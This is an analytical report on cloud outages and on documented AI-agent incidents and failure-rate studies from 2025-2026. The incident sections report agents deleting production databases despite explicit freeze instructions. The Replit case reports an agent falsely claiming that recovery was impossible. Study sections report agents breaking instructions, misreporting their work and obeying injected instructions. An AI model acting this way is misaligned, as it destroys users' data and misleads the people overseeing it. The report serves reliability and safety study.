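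The number of very large outages has not clearly fallen either. Uptime estimated in both 2024 and 2026 that 10 to 20 high-profile outages a year cause serious or severe harm worldwide.

Software or configuration error was the most common cause of major outages at outside IT providers, named by 54% of respondents. Each respondent could choose up to three causes, and only 59 people answered, so the margin of error is about 13 points. In operators' own data centers, power failures were the leading cause of the most recent impactful outage, at 45%. Nearly all respondents (92%) said human error had contributed at least a little to their major outages.

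### What users and operators report

Data center surveys miss many failures in the software that runs there. Talluri and colleagues, who counted Twitter's failures before and after its sale, built the Cloud Uptime Archive from 27 sources covering various periods between 2007 and 2024. They combined operators' status pages with user complaints to outage-tracking websites. For online games, they also looked for sudden drops in player numbers.

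The measured improvement depends on who reports the failures. The typical time between failures at current web services was ten times longer than in an older archive according to users' reports, and a hundred times longer according to operators' reports. The two groups of services are not identical, but a forecaster who used only one source could be wrong by a factor of ten. The older archive also focused on hardware and workstations, so some of the apparent improvement may come from comparing different kinds of systems.

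Repair times improved less. The typical failure lasted about as long as it did 20 years ago according to users' reports, and about five times as long according to operators' reports. The longest failures shortened by a factor of four to ten. Providers seem to have become better at preventing very long failures but no faster at fixing ordinary ones.

Talluri and colleagues also examined the causes that Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud gave for their failures in 2020. Configuration errors were the most common cause, and by a wide margin among failures that affected several regions. The researchers left out Amazon because it gave a cause for only 2.1% of its events. Failures at web and cloud services were more common on weekdays than at weekends, whereas failures in the older archive were spread evenly across the week. The researchers suspect that new software releases explain the weekday increase,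 since hardware failures don't depend on the working week.

### One fault, many customers

The formula for the survey assumes that outages are independent, but customers of the same provider often fail together. This is an example of correlated failure, in which many systems fail at once because they share a component or a cause. If 1,000 companies average 0.23 outages a year each and their outages are independent, the yearly total will usually be between 200 and 260. If all their outages come from one shared provider, most years will have none, and about one year in five will have 1,000 or more. The average is the same in both cases, so a forecaster can't work out from the survey rate how bad the worst year will be.

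Three large failures in 2024 and 2025 were of this kind. CrowdStrike makes security software that runs on customers' computers and receives frequent updates about new methods of attack. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released an update at 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024 that crashed Windows machines, and withdrew it 78 minutes later. The withdrawal protected machines that connected afterwards but did not repair those that had crashed. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

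CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the update system expected the program to supply 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. The company's tests and four earlier updates had accepted any value for the 21st, so the program never tried to read it. The July update required a specific value, and the program crashed when it tried to read it. The four successful updates therefore provided no evidence about this fault, no matter how many machines had installed them.

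CrowdStrike already released new versions of its program in stages, but not the kind of update that caused the failure. Google and Facebook had by then spent about a decade testing changes on a few machines before releasing them widely. If CrowdStrike had started with 0.1% of the machines and stopped when they crashed, the update would have hit about 8,500 machines instead of 8.5 million. After the failure, CrowdStrike began releasing these updates in stages too. By July 29, ten days after the failure, about 99% of its Windows installations were online again.

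### The AWS outage of October 2025

On the night of October 19, 2025, a fault in one database service started an outage of more than 14 hours in Amazon's Northern Virginia region. The same region had the storage outage of April 2011. *Cloud Outages, Fast and Slow* (Gupta, 2025) lists Netflix, Starbucks and United Airlines among the companies whose services went down in 2025, along with some "smart beds".

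The fault was in the system that publishes the address of DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services depend on. Software finds this address through DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, DynamoDB receives traffic through a large, changing set of load balancers, which spread requests among servers, so Amazon updates the DNS records automatically. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan of which load balancers to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, run in separate availability zones, and each checks for new plans and applies them.

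Each Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but only once, before it started. That night one Enactor was running unusually slowly. While it worked through its list of addresses, a second Enactor applied a much newer plan and began to delete old ones. The slow Enactor then replaced the new plan with its own old one, because its check was out of date. The second Enactor deleted that plan for being too old, which left DynamoDB's address record empty. The deletion also prevented every Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the record by hand.

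Running extra copies of a program protects against the loss of a machine but can also introduce faults. Amazon ran three Enactors so that updates could continue if one failed, but the fault required two of them to interfere with each other.

DynamoDB's address disappeared at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers identified the problem by 12:38 a.m. and restored the address by 2:25 a.m. Existing virtual machines kept running throughout, but customers could not start new ones. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers must check each one every few minutes, and these checks depended on DynamoDB. During the fault, the system gradually lost its leases, the records that let it manage each server.

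When DynamoDB returned, the system tried to renew the leases. There were so many leases that attempts timed out before they finished, and every timeout added another attempt to the queue. This was a recovery storm like the one in 2011, and Amazon had no established procedure for ending it. At 4:14 a.m. engineers limited incoming requests and began restarting parts of the system. The system had recovered all its leases by 5:28.

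The recovery then created a backlog of network settings, so new virtual machines started without a working connection. Automatic health checks on the load balancers alternately failed and passed some of these machines, which overloaded the checks and caused them to take working capacity out of service. Engineers stopped the automatic removals at 9:36 a.m. Virtual machines could start normally again by 1:50 p.m., and Amazon gives 2:20 p.m. as the end of the event. The address had been missing for 2 hours and 37 minutes, less than a fifth of the event's total length.

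Amazon did not finish restoring customers' databases on Redshift, its data analysis service, until 4:05 a.m. on October 21. For an hour and a half, some Redshift customers in every region could not run queries, even if they stored all their data outside Northern Virginia, because the software looked up their user groups there.

Customers also could not open support cases for nearly three hours. The support site had switched to another region, as Amazon intended, but a system that held account information was returning invalid responses, which caused the site to block legitimate users. Amazon had prepared the site to handle no response from that system, but not an invalid one. Barletta and colleagues had found the same weakness in Kubernetes.

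Amazon turned off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also promised to test the recovery of the server-management system and to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove at once. It had put a similar limit on its server-removal tool after the S3 outage of 2017, but eight years later the load balancers still had none. A provider can have years of experience with a kind of failure and still not have protected all its systems against it.

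Gupta asks whether automated programs are replacing people as the root cause of cloud failures, and compares the Enactors to agents without machine learning. The October outage fits that idea, since nobody typed a wrong command. But engineers had written a check that relied on the Enactors always running quickly, so human error also contributed. There is little survey evidence for such a shift. In Donnellan and colleagues' 2026 data, software and firmware faults overtook configuration problems as the leading cause of major IT system outages by 53% to 51% of 74 respondents, a difference of one or two people.

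### Cloudflare in November 2025

A month later, Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, had an outage that also began with an ordinary internal change. According to Cloudflare (2025), on November 18 engineers changed a database's permissions, which caused a query that built a bot-detection file to return duplicate entries. The file grew past the traffic-routing software's limit of 200 entries, and the software failed on machines across the network.

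The engineers were making the permissions change to the database in stages, which should have limited the damage. But the query ran every five minutes, and the file it produced went to the whole network without a staged rollout. The network failed when the query ran on an updated part of the database and recovered when it ran on an older part. This pattern made the engineers suspect an attack, and they grew more suspicious when Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's infrastructure, happened to go down at the same time. Most traffic returned after about three hours, and all services after nearly six.

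Cloudflare called this its worst outage since 2019 and wrote that no other in more than six years had stopped most of its core traffic. A single six-year gap is weak evidence for a rate. If such outages occur at random, the 95% confidence interval for the average gap runs from under two years to more than two centuries.

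## The first recorded agent failures, 2025 to 2026

By the time of the Amazon and Cloudflare outages in late 2025, AI agents had begun to damage live systems. Five early cases are unusually well documented because someone involved in each published an account.

### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent nine days building an app by describing it in plain language to Replit's agent. According to SaaStr, Lemkin had not realized that the app used one database for both testing and live data. The agent could therefore change live records while it worked on the code.

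Lemkin told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, to make no changes. Replit had no technical way to enforce that instruction. After some database queries returned nothing, the agent ran commands that deleted the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

The agent then reported that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. This was false, and Lemkin recovered the data manually. SaaStr describes the report as attempted concealment but also notes that the agent had no access to Replit's backup documentation, so the agent may simply have been wrong. Lemkin told Fortune that, given what these tools are like, users should challenge such claims.

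The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", but a language model's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence of what led to it. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) provided better evidence by rebuilding the situation offline in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. Current models wiped the live records in about half of the runs when the app's tests used the live database, and in none when the tests had a separate one. This supports the view that the shared database was the main weakness.

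Within 72 hours Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would separate test and live databases automatically and make rollback easier. Replit also began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. SaaStr doubted that this mode would enforce a freeze.

### Kiro and AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025

Four people familiar with the AWS interruption told the Financial Times that Kiro had chosen to delete and rebuild an environment. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds, from the same report, that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who used them. Those engineers did not need a second person's approval for their changes, although AWS normally required it. A senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

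Amazon blamed user error. It told the newspaper that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro, by default, requests authorization before acting. In a public rebuttal, Amazon added that the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

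Both accounts describe too much access, and the rebuttal does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment. It is unclear whether anyone approved the deletion. If Kiro's default setting was on, an engineer must have approved it, and "user error" is a fair description. If someone had turned the setting off, Kiro could have deleted the environment without approval. The senior employee's remark that engineers let the agent work "without intervention" suggests that the setting was off.

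Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures for changes made with or without AI.

The Financial Times's sources described a second incident, involving another coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that this incident affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened, but elsewhere within Amazon.

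None of these accounts explains why the December recovery took 13 hours or whether Amazon lost any data.

### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

On February 26, 2026, a coding agent deleted the entire live infrastructure of DataTalks.Club, an online course platform. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the platform, published a post-mortem titled *How I Dropped Our Production Database* under the name alexeyondata.

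Grigorev was moving a second website to AWS and let the agent, Claude Code, run Terraform, which records the resources it manages in a state file. To save $5 to $10 a month, Grigorev added the new site to the setup that already managed the course platform, although Claude Code had advised keeping them separate.

The state file was still on Grigorev's old computer. Without it, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began to create it again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the process and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources.

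The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the whole course platform. It then said it would run "terraform destroy", a command that deletes everything listed in the state file, because this would be cleaner than removing the duplicates one at a time. Grigorev had not noticed the switch, so he thought the plan sounded logical and let the agent run the command.

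The command deleted the database, the network, the load balancers and the automatic backups. The database held two and a half years of students' homework and projects. Grigorev paid for a faster support plan, which added about 10% to the cloud bill, and Amazon's staff found a backup that customers could not see. They restored the database 24 hours after the deletion.

Grigorev accepted the blame for relying too much on the agent, but there had been some supervision. Grigorev had already stopped one mistake that evening and knew the final command was coming, but did not have the list of resources it would delete.

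Grigorev now reads every Terraform plan and runs the commands personally. The platform has deletion protection and extra backups that Terraform does not manage. Each night, software restores the latest backup to a new database and checks that it can read the data.

### Amazon's retail site, March 2026

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's retail site had four high-severity incidents in one week. In one, customers could not check out or see prices and account details for about six hours. Amazon attributed that outage to a faulty software deployment.

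The dispute over AI's role began with a briefing note for a meeting of engineers. The note, quoted in the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, described a trend of incidents with a "high blast radius". The contributing factors it listed included new uses of generative AI for which Amazon had not fully established safeguards.

Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon acknowledged that its systems had let the engineer's error spread further than it should have, and it updated its internal guidance. It did not say which incident this was, so outsiders cannot tell how much damage the bad advice caused.

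Both statements could be true. According to Roytburg, the note described a pattern dating back to the third quarter of 2025, whereas Amazon's reply covered incidents from a single week. A change can also be "AI-assisted" without containing any code written by AI.

Job cuts are another possible explanation for the trend. Engineers told the Financial Times that their teams faced more urgent incidents each day because of layoffs, a claim Amazon disputed. The newspaper also reported that, in response, junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague to approve AI-assisted changes, but Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements.

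This is the weakest of the five cases as evidence about agents, because in the only incident that Amazon linked to AI, the tool gave advice and a person made the change.

### PocketOS, April 2026

On April 24, 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's test environment when a login credential did not match. The next day, the company's founder, Crane, described what followed in a post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for an access token, a string that works like a password, and found one in an unrelated file.

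Someone at PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also gave permission to delete volumes. The agent sent one request to delete a volume, and Railway's software carried it out without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live database and its backups.

The agent carried out the deletion even though Cursor's instructions and PocketOS's own prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Crane also pointed to a December 2025 case in which a Cursor agent ran commands after a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". A Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, a setting that is supposed to stop the agent from making changes.

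Crane wrote that every Railway token had full access. Railway's Abdelwahab replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that tokens with narrower access existed, but conceded that this option was not obvious when creating a token. Abdelwahab also explained that a volume deleted through Railway's website could be recovered for 48 hours, while a deletion through its API took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour recovery period to both.

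PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, car rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping to rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the data from separate disaster backups. Crane announced the recovery on April 27, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), so the live data was missing for about three days. The 30 hours in earlier accounts is how long it had been missing when Crane wrote the post.

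Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost a live database through the same kind of request. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) describes trying to delete one of two conflicting volumes and picking the wrong one. The post does not mention an agent. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, but PocketOS's data was later recovered, so Railway might have been able to save this customer's data too.

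The two deletions also show how counting incidents from news reports can mislead. The PocketOS deletion, by an agent, made the news, while the earlier one, by a person, got a single reply on a support forum. A researcher relying on news reports would count only the agent's deletion, although the same missing safeguard allowed both.

### Four catalogues

Several research teams have collected agent failures more systematically. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) and the ROGUE-AI project (Wang, Alam and colleagues) gathered public reports from many kinds of sources. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) searched problem reports on GitHub, a website where programmers share and discuss code. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) started from two existing databases of AI incidents.

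| Catalogue | Cases | Where the cases came from | What the researchers included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Incident Registry | 487 | Security advisories, company and researcher disclosures, press and legal records | Actual harm, attempted attacks and demonstrated weaknesses |
| ROGUE-AI | 199 | Web searches for incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026 | Harmful actions by agents and successful attacks, including demonstrations on real products |
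| Al Hasan and Biswas | 547 | 16,586 GitHub issues about 13 coding models and tools | Unintended harm during ordinary use |
| Wang, Zhu and colleagues | 695 | 3,754 records in two incident databases | Breakdowns between people and agents that had negative consequences |

Adding the totals would count some events more than once. The Replit deletion, for example, is in both the registry and ROGUE-AI. The catalogues also define "agent" differently. Wang, Zhu and colleagues include systems that do little on their own, and their first example is the Bing chatbot that told a journalist in 2023 that it loved him.

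### How disclosure shapes the mix

In 336 of the registry's 487 records, a generative AI system took the action itself. Of these, 81 (24%) involved realized harm, meaning that a real person or organization suffered a consequence. It would be easy to read this as a one-in-four chance that an agent failure does damage, but the share mostly reflects who reported what. The full registry makes this clear:

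| How the event became known | Records | With realized harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks or attempts seen in real use | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Failures without an attacker | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations | 285 | 5 | 2% |
| Total | 487 | 184 | 38% |

Security researchers usually publish a weakness before it has harmed anyone. In June 2025, for example, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The registry lists the event as having no realized harm because nobody documented an affected customer. If researchers published another 100 weaknesses like this one, the share of events with realized harm would fall from 24% to 19% even if agents behaved the same.

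A few sources strongly affect the share of records with realized harm. One security blog supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realized harm, and excluding it raises the share to 31%. Excluding the ten largest sources, which supplied half the records, raises it to 40%.

Realized harm is also more common in the registry among more autonomous agents, at 8% of records for assistants and 54% for fully autonomous systems. Greater autonomy may well increase the risk, but this comparison cannot establish by how much. Kumar and colleagues warn that the groups' records came to light in different ways. Systems that ask for approval before acting have only two records from attacks in real use or failures without an attacker, compared with 33 for fully autonomous systems.

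Disclosure also affects what the causes appear to be. ROGUE-AI attributes 82 of its 199 incidents to untrusted instructions, where an agent obeys text it should have treated only as information. Another 27 involved unchecked authority, 27 involved goal overreach (the agent did more than its task required), and 25 involved a wrong target, such as a live system instead of a test copy. The remaining 38 had other causes.

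Of the 72 incidents in which Wang, Alam and colleagues found real-world harm, 62 had no attacker. The numbers above make trickery look like the main cause of agent failures, but many of the 82 cases are probably demonstrations, which security researchers have good reason to produce and publish. A company deciding how to protect its database would learn more from the 62 harmful incidents that had no attacker.

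GitHub reports have a different bias, because they come from users annoyed enough to write one. Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the 547 failures (60%) as high or critical in severity, and 170 involved data loss. One user asked Claude Code to set up a development database and discovered six months later that it had chosen a business plan, which had cost $2,400 instead of about $30. Users are much less likely to report an agent that wasted two minutes, so the severe share of all failures is probably far below 60%.

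More than 65% of the GitHub failures happened during bug fixing or setup and configuration. These tasks may be especially risky because they require changes to a working system, or developers may use agents for them most often.

### Errors and missing cases

Many reports of agent failures contain mistakes. Wang, Alam and colleagues compared 253 incident records with the most detailed source available for each, and corrected 76 of them, usually by changing a number, a date or a model's name. Seven records remained unconfirmed, and the sources contradicted two. The broadcaster's investigation blamed human error for one of those two, the reported deletion of a finished season of a Swedish television show. AI agents did most of the checking, and people settled the cases the agents could not.

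Incident catalogues also include disputed claims. An AI-generated entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), states that Amazon's retail outages also affected AWS, which Amazon denies. Wang, Zhu and colleagues write that Kiro "bypassed" a required two-person approval. According to The Decoder, the engineers did not need that approval, which would mean there was no such control for the agent to get around.

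Even catalogues of public incidents are incomplete. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found candidates by searching for product names, tags and words in titles. To check what this missed, they read a random sample of 280 of the 2,775 records the search had excluded, and 23 (8.2%) belonged in the collection. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, so the two databases probably hold over 900 relevant cases instead of 695.

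The databases also overlap surprisingly little. Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared 20 incidents from one with 16 from the other, all with "agent" in the title, and only six appeared in both. Ecologists use such overlaps to estimate the size of animal populations. If the two databases had collected incidents independently, the estimated total would be

20 × 16 / 6 ≈ 53,

of which the databases together contain 30. The true number is probably higher, because both rely on press reports and are likely to find the same well-known cases. Incidents that companies never disclosed had no chance of appearing in either database, and Kumar and colleagues caution that duplicate reports cannot reveal how many of those there are.

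### Why the counts give no failure rate

The number of cases in a catalogue is the product of four things:

cases = runs × failure rate × share made public × share collected

The catalogues supply only the number of publicly reported failures. If agent runs grow tenfold in a year, the failure rate halves, and growing press interest doubles the share of failures that become public, that number grows tenfold. It would grow by the same amount if use and reporting stayed the same and agents became ten times as likely to fail.

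Even if AI companies published the number of runs, a forecaster would still need to know what share of failures becomes public, and that share probably differs greatly between companies. Grigorev and Crane each wrote a detailed account within days, but the Kiro interruption became widely known only when employees spoke to a newspaper two months later.

The 3.3% in the GitHub study (547 of 16,586 issues) is a share of issues, which are complaints or requests, rather than of uses of the tool. If the number of other issues doubled, the percentage would fall by nearly half even though the agents failed just as often.

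Aviation has faced the same problem for much longer. NASA collects voluntary safety reports from people in the industry and, as Kumar and colleagues note, states that the reports cannot be used to estimate how often safety problems occur or whether they are becoming more common. The reports still help identify hazards, and catalogues of agent failures can too.

Counts from vendors need even more caution. Cyera, which listed 188 cases, sells a product called Agent Guardian, so it has a commercial interest in the problem looking large. Its list is best used as a set of leads to check against original sources. When Wang, Alam and colleagues checked records against original sources for ROGUE-AI, three in ten needed a correction.

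## Whether agent failure rates are falling, 2025 to 2026

Several studies from 2026 can provide failure rates because, unlike the incident catalogues, they measured how much people used agents as well as how often the agents failed. The largest, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), examined 20,574 sessions in which developers used coding agents for everyday programming. It counted an episode each time a developer visibly corrected the agent or objected to its work. In one case, a developer asked for pagination on a web page and the agent added endless scrolling instead, so the developer had to ask how to reach the next page.

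The sessions came from 1,639 public code repositories whose developers had chosen to publish their logs. A language model proposed 29,896 episodes, and a second pass discarded nearly half because the logs did not support them. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining 16,118 and judged 93% of those 200 genuine.

From February 2025 to April 2026, episodes per developer message fell by 2.64 × 10⁻⁴ a day, or about 0.12 over the 15 months. The study's averages imply an overall rate of roughly 0.1, or one correction for every ten messages, so the rate probably fell by more than half.

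### A change in the mix of sessions

Part of this decline may come from a shift toward command-line sessions rather than from better agents. In about 12,200 of the sessions, developers used an agent inside a code editor and supervised it closely. In the other 8,300 or so, they used an agent from the command line, where people tend to hand over larger tasks. Editor sessions averaged 0.132 episodes per message, compared with 0.051 for command-line sessions. The command-line sessions were concentrated in the later months, with 5,785 of them coming from a dataset that begins in January 2026, so the overall rate would have fallen even if neither kind of session had improved.

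If the command-line share rose from 10% to 80% while both rates stayed constant, the overall rate would fall by 0.7 × 0.081, or 0.057, nearly half the measured decline. A complete switch from editor to command line would lower it by 0.081. The fitted trend could exaggerate that drop, because a straight line fitted to a sudden drop halfway through a period falls by 1.5 times the size of the drop. A complete and sudden switch could therefore produce the entire measured decline of about 0.12.

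The real change was probably less extreme, so agents likely improved, but we can't tell by how much. Tang and colleagues estimated separate trends for editor and command-line sessions, but only for the share of all episodes that each kind of failure made up, not for the overall rate. They acknowledge that changes in the models are hard to separate from changes in the mix of sessions. They have published data on every session, so another researcher could estimate separate trends in the overall rate.

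The failure rate per message is also hard to interpret. If agents now do more work per message, the rate understates their improvement. But a developer who leaves an agent to work alone for longer may also read less of its output and miss more of its mistakes. The count leaves out failures that developers miss or quietly fix. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) classifies silent failures in one live agent system, drawing on 22 post-mortems.

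### Broken instructions and false reports

The agent broke an explicit instruction in 38% of episodes, making this the most common problem. In 23%, it misreported its own work, for example by claiming that a feature worked when it did not. An episode could have more than one problem. Both shares grew over the 15 months.

These failures can make up a growing share of the total while becoming less frequent. If the overall rate fell from 0.16 to 0.04 episodes per message while the share with broken instructions rose from 30% to 45%, broken instructions would have dropped from 0.048 to 0.018 per message. They would have declined more slowly than other mistakes, such as faulty code. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code more than following instructions or reporting honestly, because tests can check code automatically.

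The evidence for the shift is stronger for broken instructions than for false reports. The share of broken instructions rose significantly in both editor and command-line sessions, while the share of false reports did not rise significantly in either alone. False reports are more common on the command line (27% of episodes, compared with 20% in editors), so the growth of command-line use may explain much of their apparent increase.

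### Damage that was hard to reverse

In 90.5% of episodes, the only harm to the developer was wasted effort and lost trust. The agent damaged code or another system in 1,372 episodes, about one for every 15 sessions. Nearly all of that damage was easy to undo, and only 11 episodes involved damage that was hard to reverse. In one of them, an agent helping to set up passwordless login repeatedly changed the Terraform files that defined an application's user accounts. According to the developer, the changes destroyed existing user data, and a later plan would have deleted the accounts again.

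Eleven episodes in 20,574 sessions is one per 1,870 sessions. The 95% confidence interval, which accounts only for chance, runs from about one per 1,000 to one per 3,700. The percentages imply that six of the 11 episodes were in command-line sessions and five in editor sessions. The rate per session was therefore about 75% higher on the command line, but with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance.

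Classification errors could matter more than chance. The language model that rated severity agreed with the experts in only 64% of a sample of 100 episodes. If one in 200 of the 1,361 episodes rated "easily reversed" was hard to reverse, the total would rise from 11 to about 18. Tang and colleagues repeated the analysis on 500 sessions with a different model and found that the hard-to-reverse share stayed below 2%. That limit is far too loose to confirm a share of 0.07%, since it allows up to seven cases among the 362 episodes in that trial.

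A forecaster can cautiously use one severe failure per one or two thousand sessions as a starting rate for this kind of programming, but not as evidence of a trend. If the rate had halved midway through a period of steady use, we would expect about seven cases in the first half and four in the second, but chance often produces a split like that even when the rate stays the same. The data also leave out private company projects, where an agent might have access to a live customer database.

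Episodes also cluster by repository, so an average can misrepresent a single project. After a session with at least one episode, the next session in the same repository also had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without any. Some projects evidently have more trouble than others, or problems persist until someone fixes the cause.

### Repeating the same task

Benchmarks give every model the same tasks, so changes in how agents are used don't affect the comparison. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It used 165 tasks from GAIA, which require web browsing and work with files, and 26 from τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from an airline's customers. Each agent attempted every task five times.

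The researchers divided reliability into four dimensions. Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it still succeeds when someone rewords the request or a tool malfunctions. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds. Safety depends on how often it breaks rules and how much harm that causes.

One of their measures of consistency works as follows. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its score for that task is

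(2p − 1)²

and its overall score is the average across tasks. With five attempts, the possible scores are:

| Successful attempts out of five | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.04 |

Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of their attempts at ten tasks. One always completes the same eight and never the other two, so it scores 1. The other completes every task four times out of five and scores 0.36. A company could use the first agent safely by not giving it those two tasks, but it would have to check everything the second one did.

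Over the 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only a little. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, with safety kept separate. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. The newest models compared were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the results don't cover models released since mid-2026.

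Consistency can fall even as failures become rarer, so this result doesn't show that agents fail about as often as they used to. An agent that goes from never completing a task to completing it four times out of five has cut its failures by 80%, yet its consistency score drops from 1 to 0.36. Forecasters can get the failure rate per attempt from accuracy, which improved a great deal. Consistency matters more for judging how far to rely on a successful trial, since an agent that fails one attempt in five still has a 33% chance of passing five trials in a row.

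Reliability also improved more in some respects than in others. Recent models judged their own chances of success much more accurately, and the newest ones broke far fewer rules about refunds, identity checks and unauthorized changes. Most models also coped well when the researchers made tools fail 20% of the time. But many still gave different results when someone reworded the instructions without changing their meaning.

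The fall in rule violations is the result most relevant to incidents, but the test is too small to detect rare disasters. It has 130 runs (26 tasks, five attempts each), and an agent with no severe violations in them could still have a true violation rate of about one in 43 runs. A language model judged the violations and may have made mistakes.

Some apparent failures came from errors in the benchmark, which can make an agent that solves a task correctly look both inaccurate and overconfident. An earlier review had found errors, such as wrong answers in the answer key, in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Agents were significantly more accurate on those 26 tasks than on the original 50, and their confidence matched their results better.

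### How companies restrict agents

In live systems, the failure rate depends on both the model and what a company allows the agent to do. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the developers of 86 agents in live or pilot use between April and November 2025. Of the 60 who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 interviews, the agent followed a sequence of tasks that people had set in advance.

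Many teams also limited the damage an agent could do. One agent that investigated faults could read from live systems but could write only bug reports, which engineers reviewed. Agents with permission to make changes worked in a sandbox, and their changes had to pass automatic checks before reaching the live system. Other companies gave an agent the same permissions as its user, as AWS did with Kiro, but this offers little protection if the user has broad permissions.

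These restrictions make it hard to forecast what will happen once companies relax them. Suppose an agent makes a harmful mistake once in 1,000 steps, and a person checks its work every ten steps. About 1% of the stretches between checks will contain a harmful mistake. If the company switches to a model that makes a tenth as many of these mistakes per step but lets it take 200 steps between checks, the share rises to about 2%. Spotify had similar protection early in its move to Kubernetes, when its older servers limited the damage from deleted clusters.

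A newer model doesn't always make a particular agent more reliable. Some teams told Pan and colleagues that they had tuned their agents' instructions and tests to an older model and that upgrades broke those agents, so they kept the old model running alongside the new one. An upgrade can undo some earlier repairs while it removes other faults.

The survey is only a rough guide to how common these practices are. With 60 answers, the 68% figure has a margin of error of about 12 points, and many respondents probably came from the researchers' own professional networks. Pan and colleagues advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates because practice was changing quickly.

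### Agents that investigate incidents

Some companies use agents to find the causes of faults in their cloud systems. The failure rates of these agents could be unusually easy to measure, because each incident is a separate case and engineers often learn the actual cause later. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* maps 1,794 studies and gives agents that operate clouds their own category, but it lists getting agents to operate dependably among the main gaps in the research.

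A failure rate for such agents also depends on what counts as an error. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) follows an agent through eight database incidents in ten days. The agent eventually found the right cause every time, but it often announced a wrong cause first, released a fix and then had to withdraw it. On each day with an incident, the team made two to four deployments to the live system.

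In all five incidents that involved concurrency, where several processes use the same data at once, the investigation began with a false start. In one, the team used measurements to rule out six explanations before solving the problem by raising a limit from five to eight.

The agent's error rate in these eight incidents was therefore zero if we judge its final answer, but at least 63% if we judge its first. With so few incidents, the 95% confidence interval for five out of eight is 24% to 91%. A company that recorded only whether the agent found the cause would miss the wrong fixes, each of which changed a live system and could have caused another incident.

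### AI use and delivery stability

In 2024, DORA's surveys of software teams linked AI use to less stable delivery. DORA's *2025 state of ai assisted software development* (2025) linked AI adoption to faster delivery for the first time, but still to more instability. Google Cloud (2025) attributed the instability to the greater volume of changes at companies without strong automated testing, good version control and fast feedback.

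The survey of nearly 5,000 people does not measure how often agents fail. DORA's method, as quoted by RedMonk (2025), compares two people with the same traits, environment and processes, one of whom uses AI more. The heavier user reports more instability. AI may cause the difference, but teams that were already struggling to keep up may also have turned to AI more. "AI adoption" includes both asking a chatbot for advice and letting an agent change a live system.

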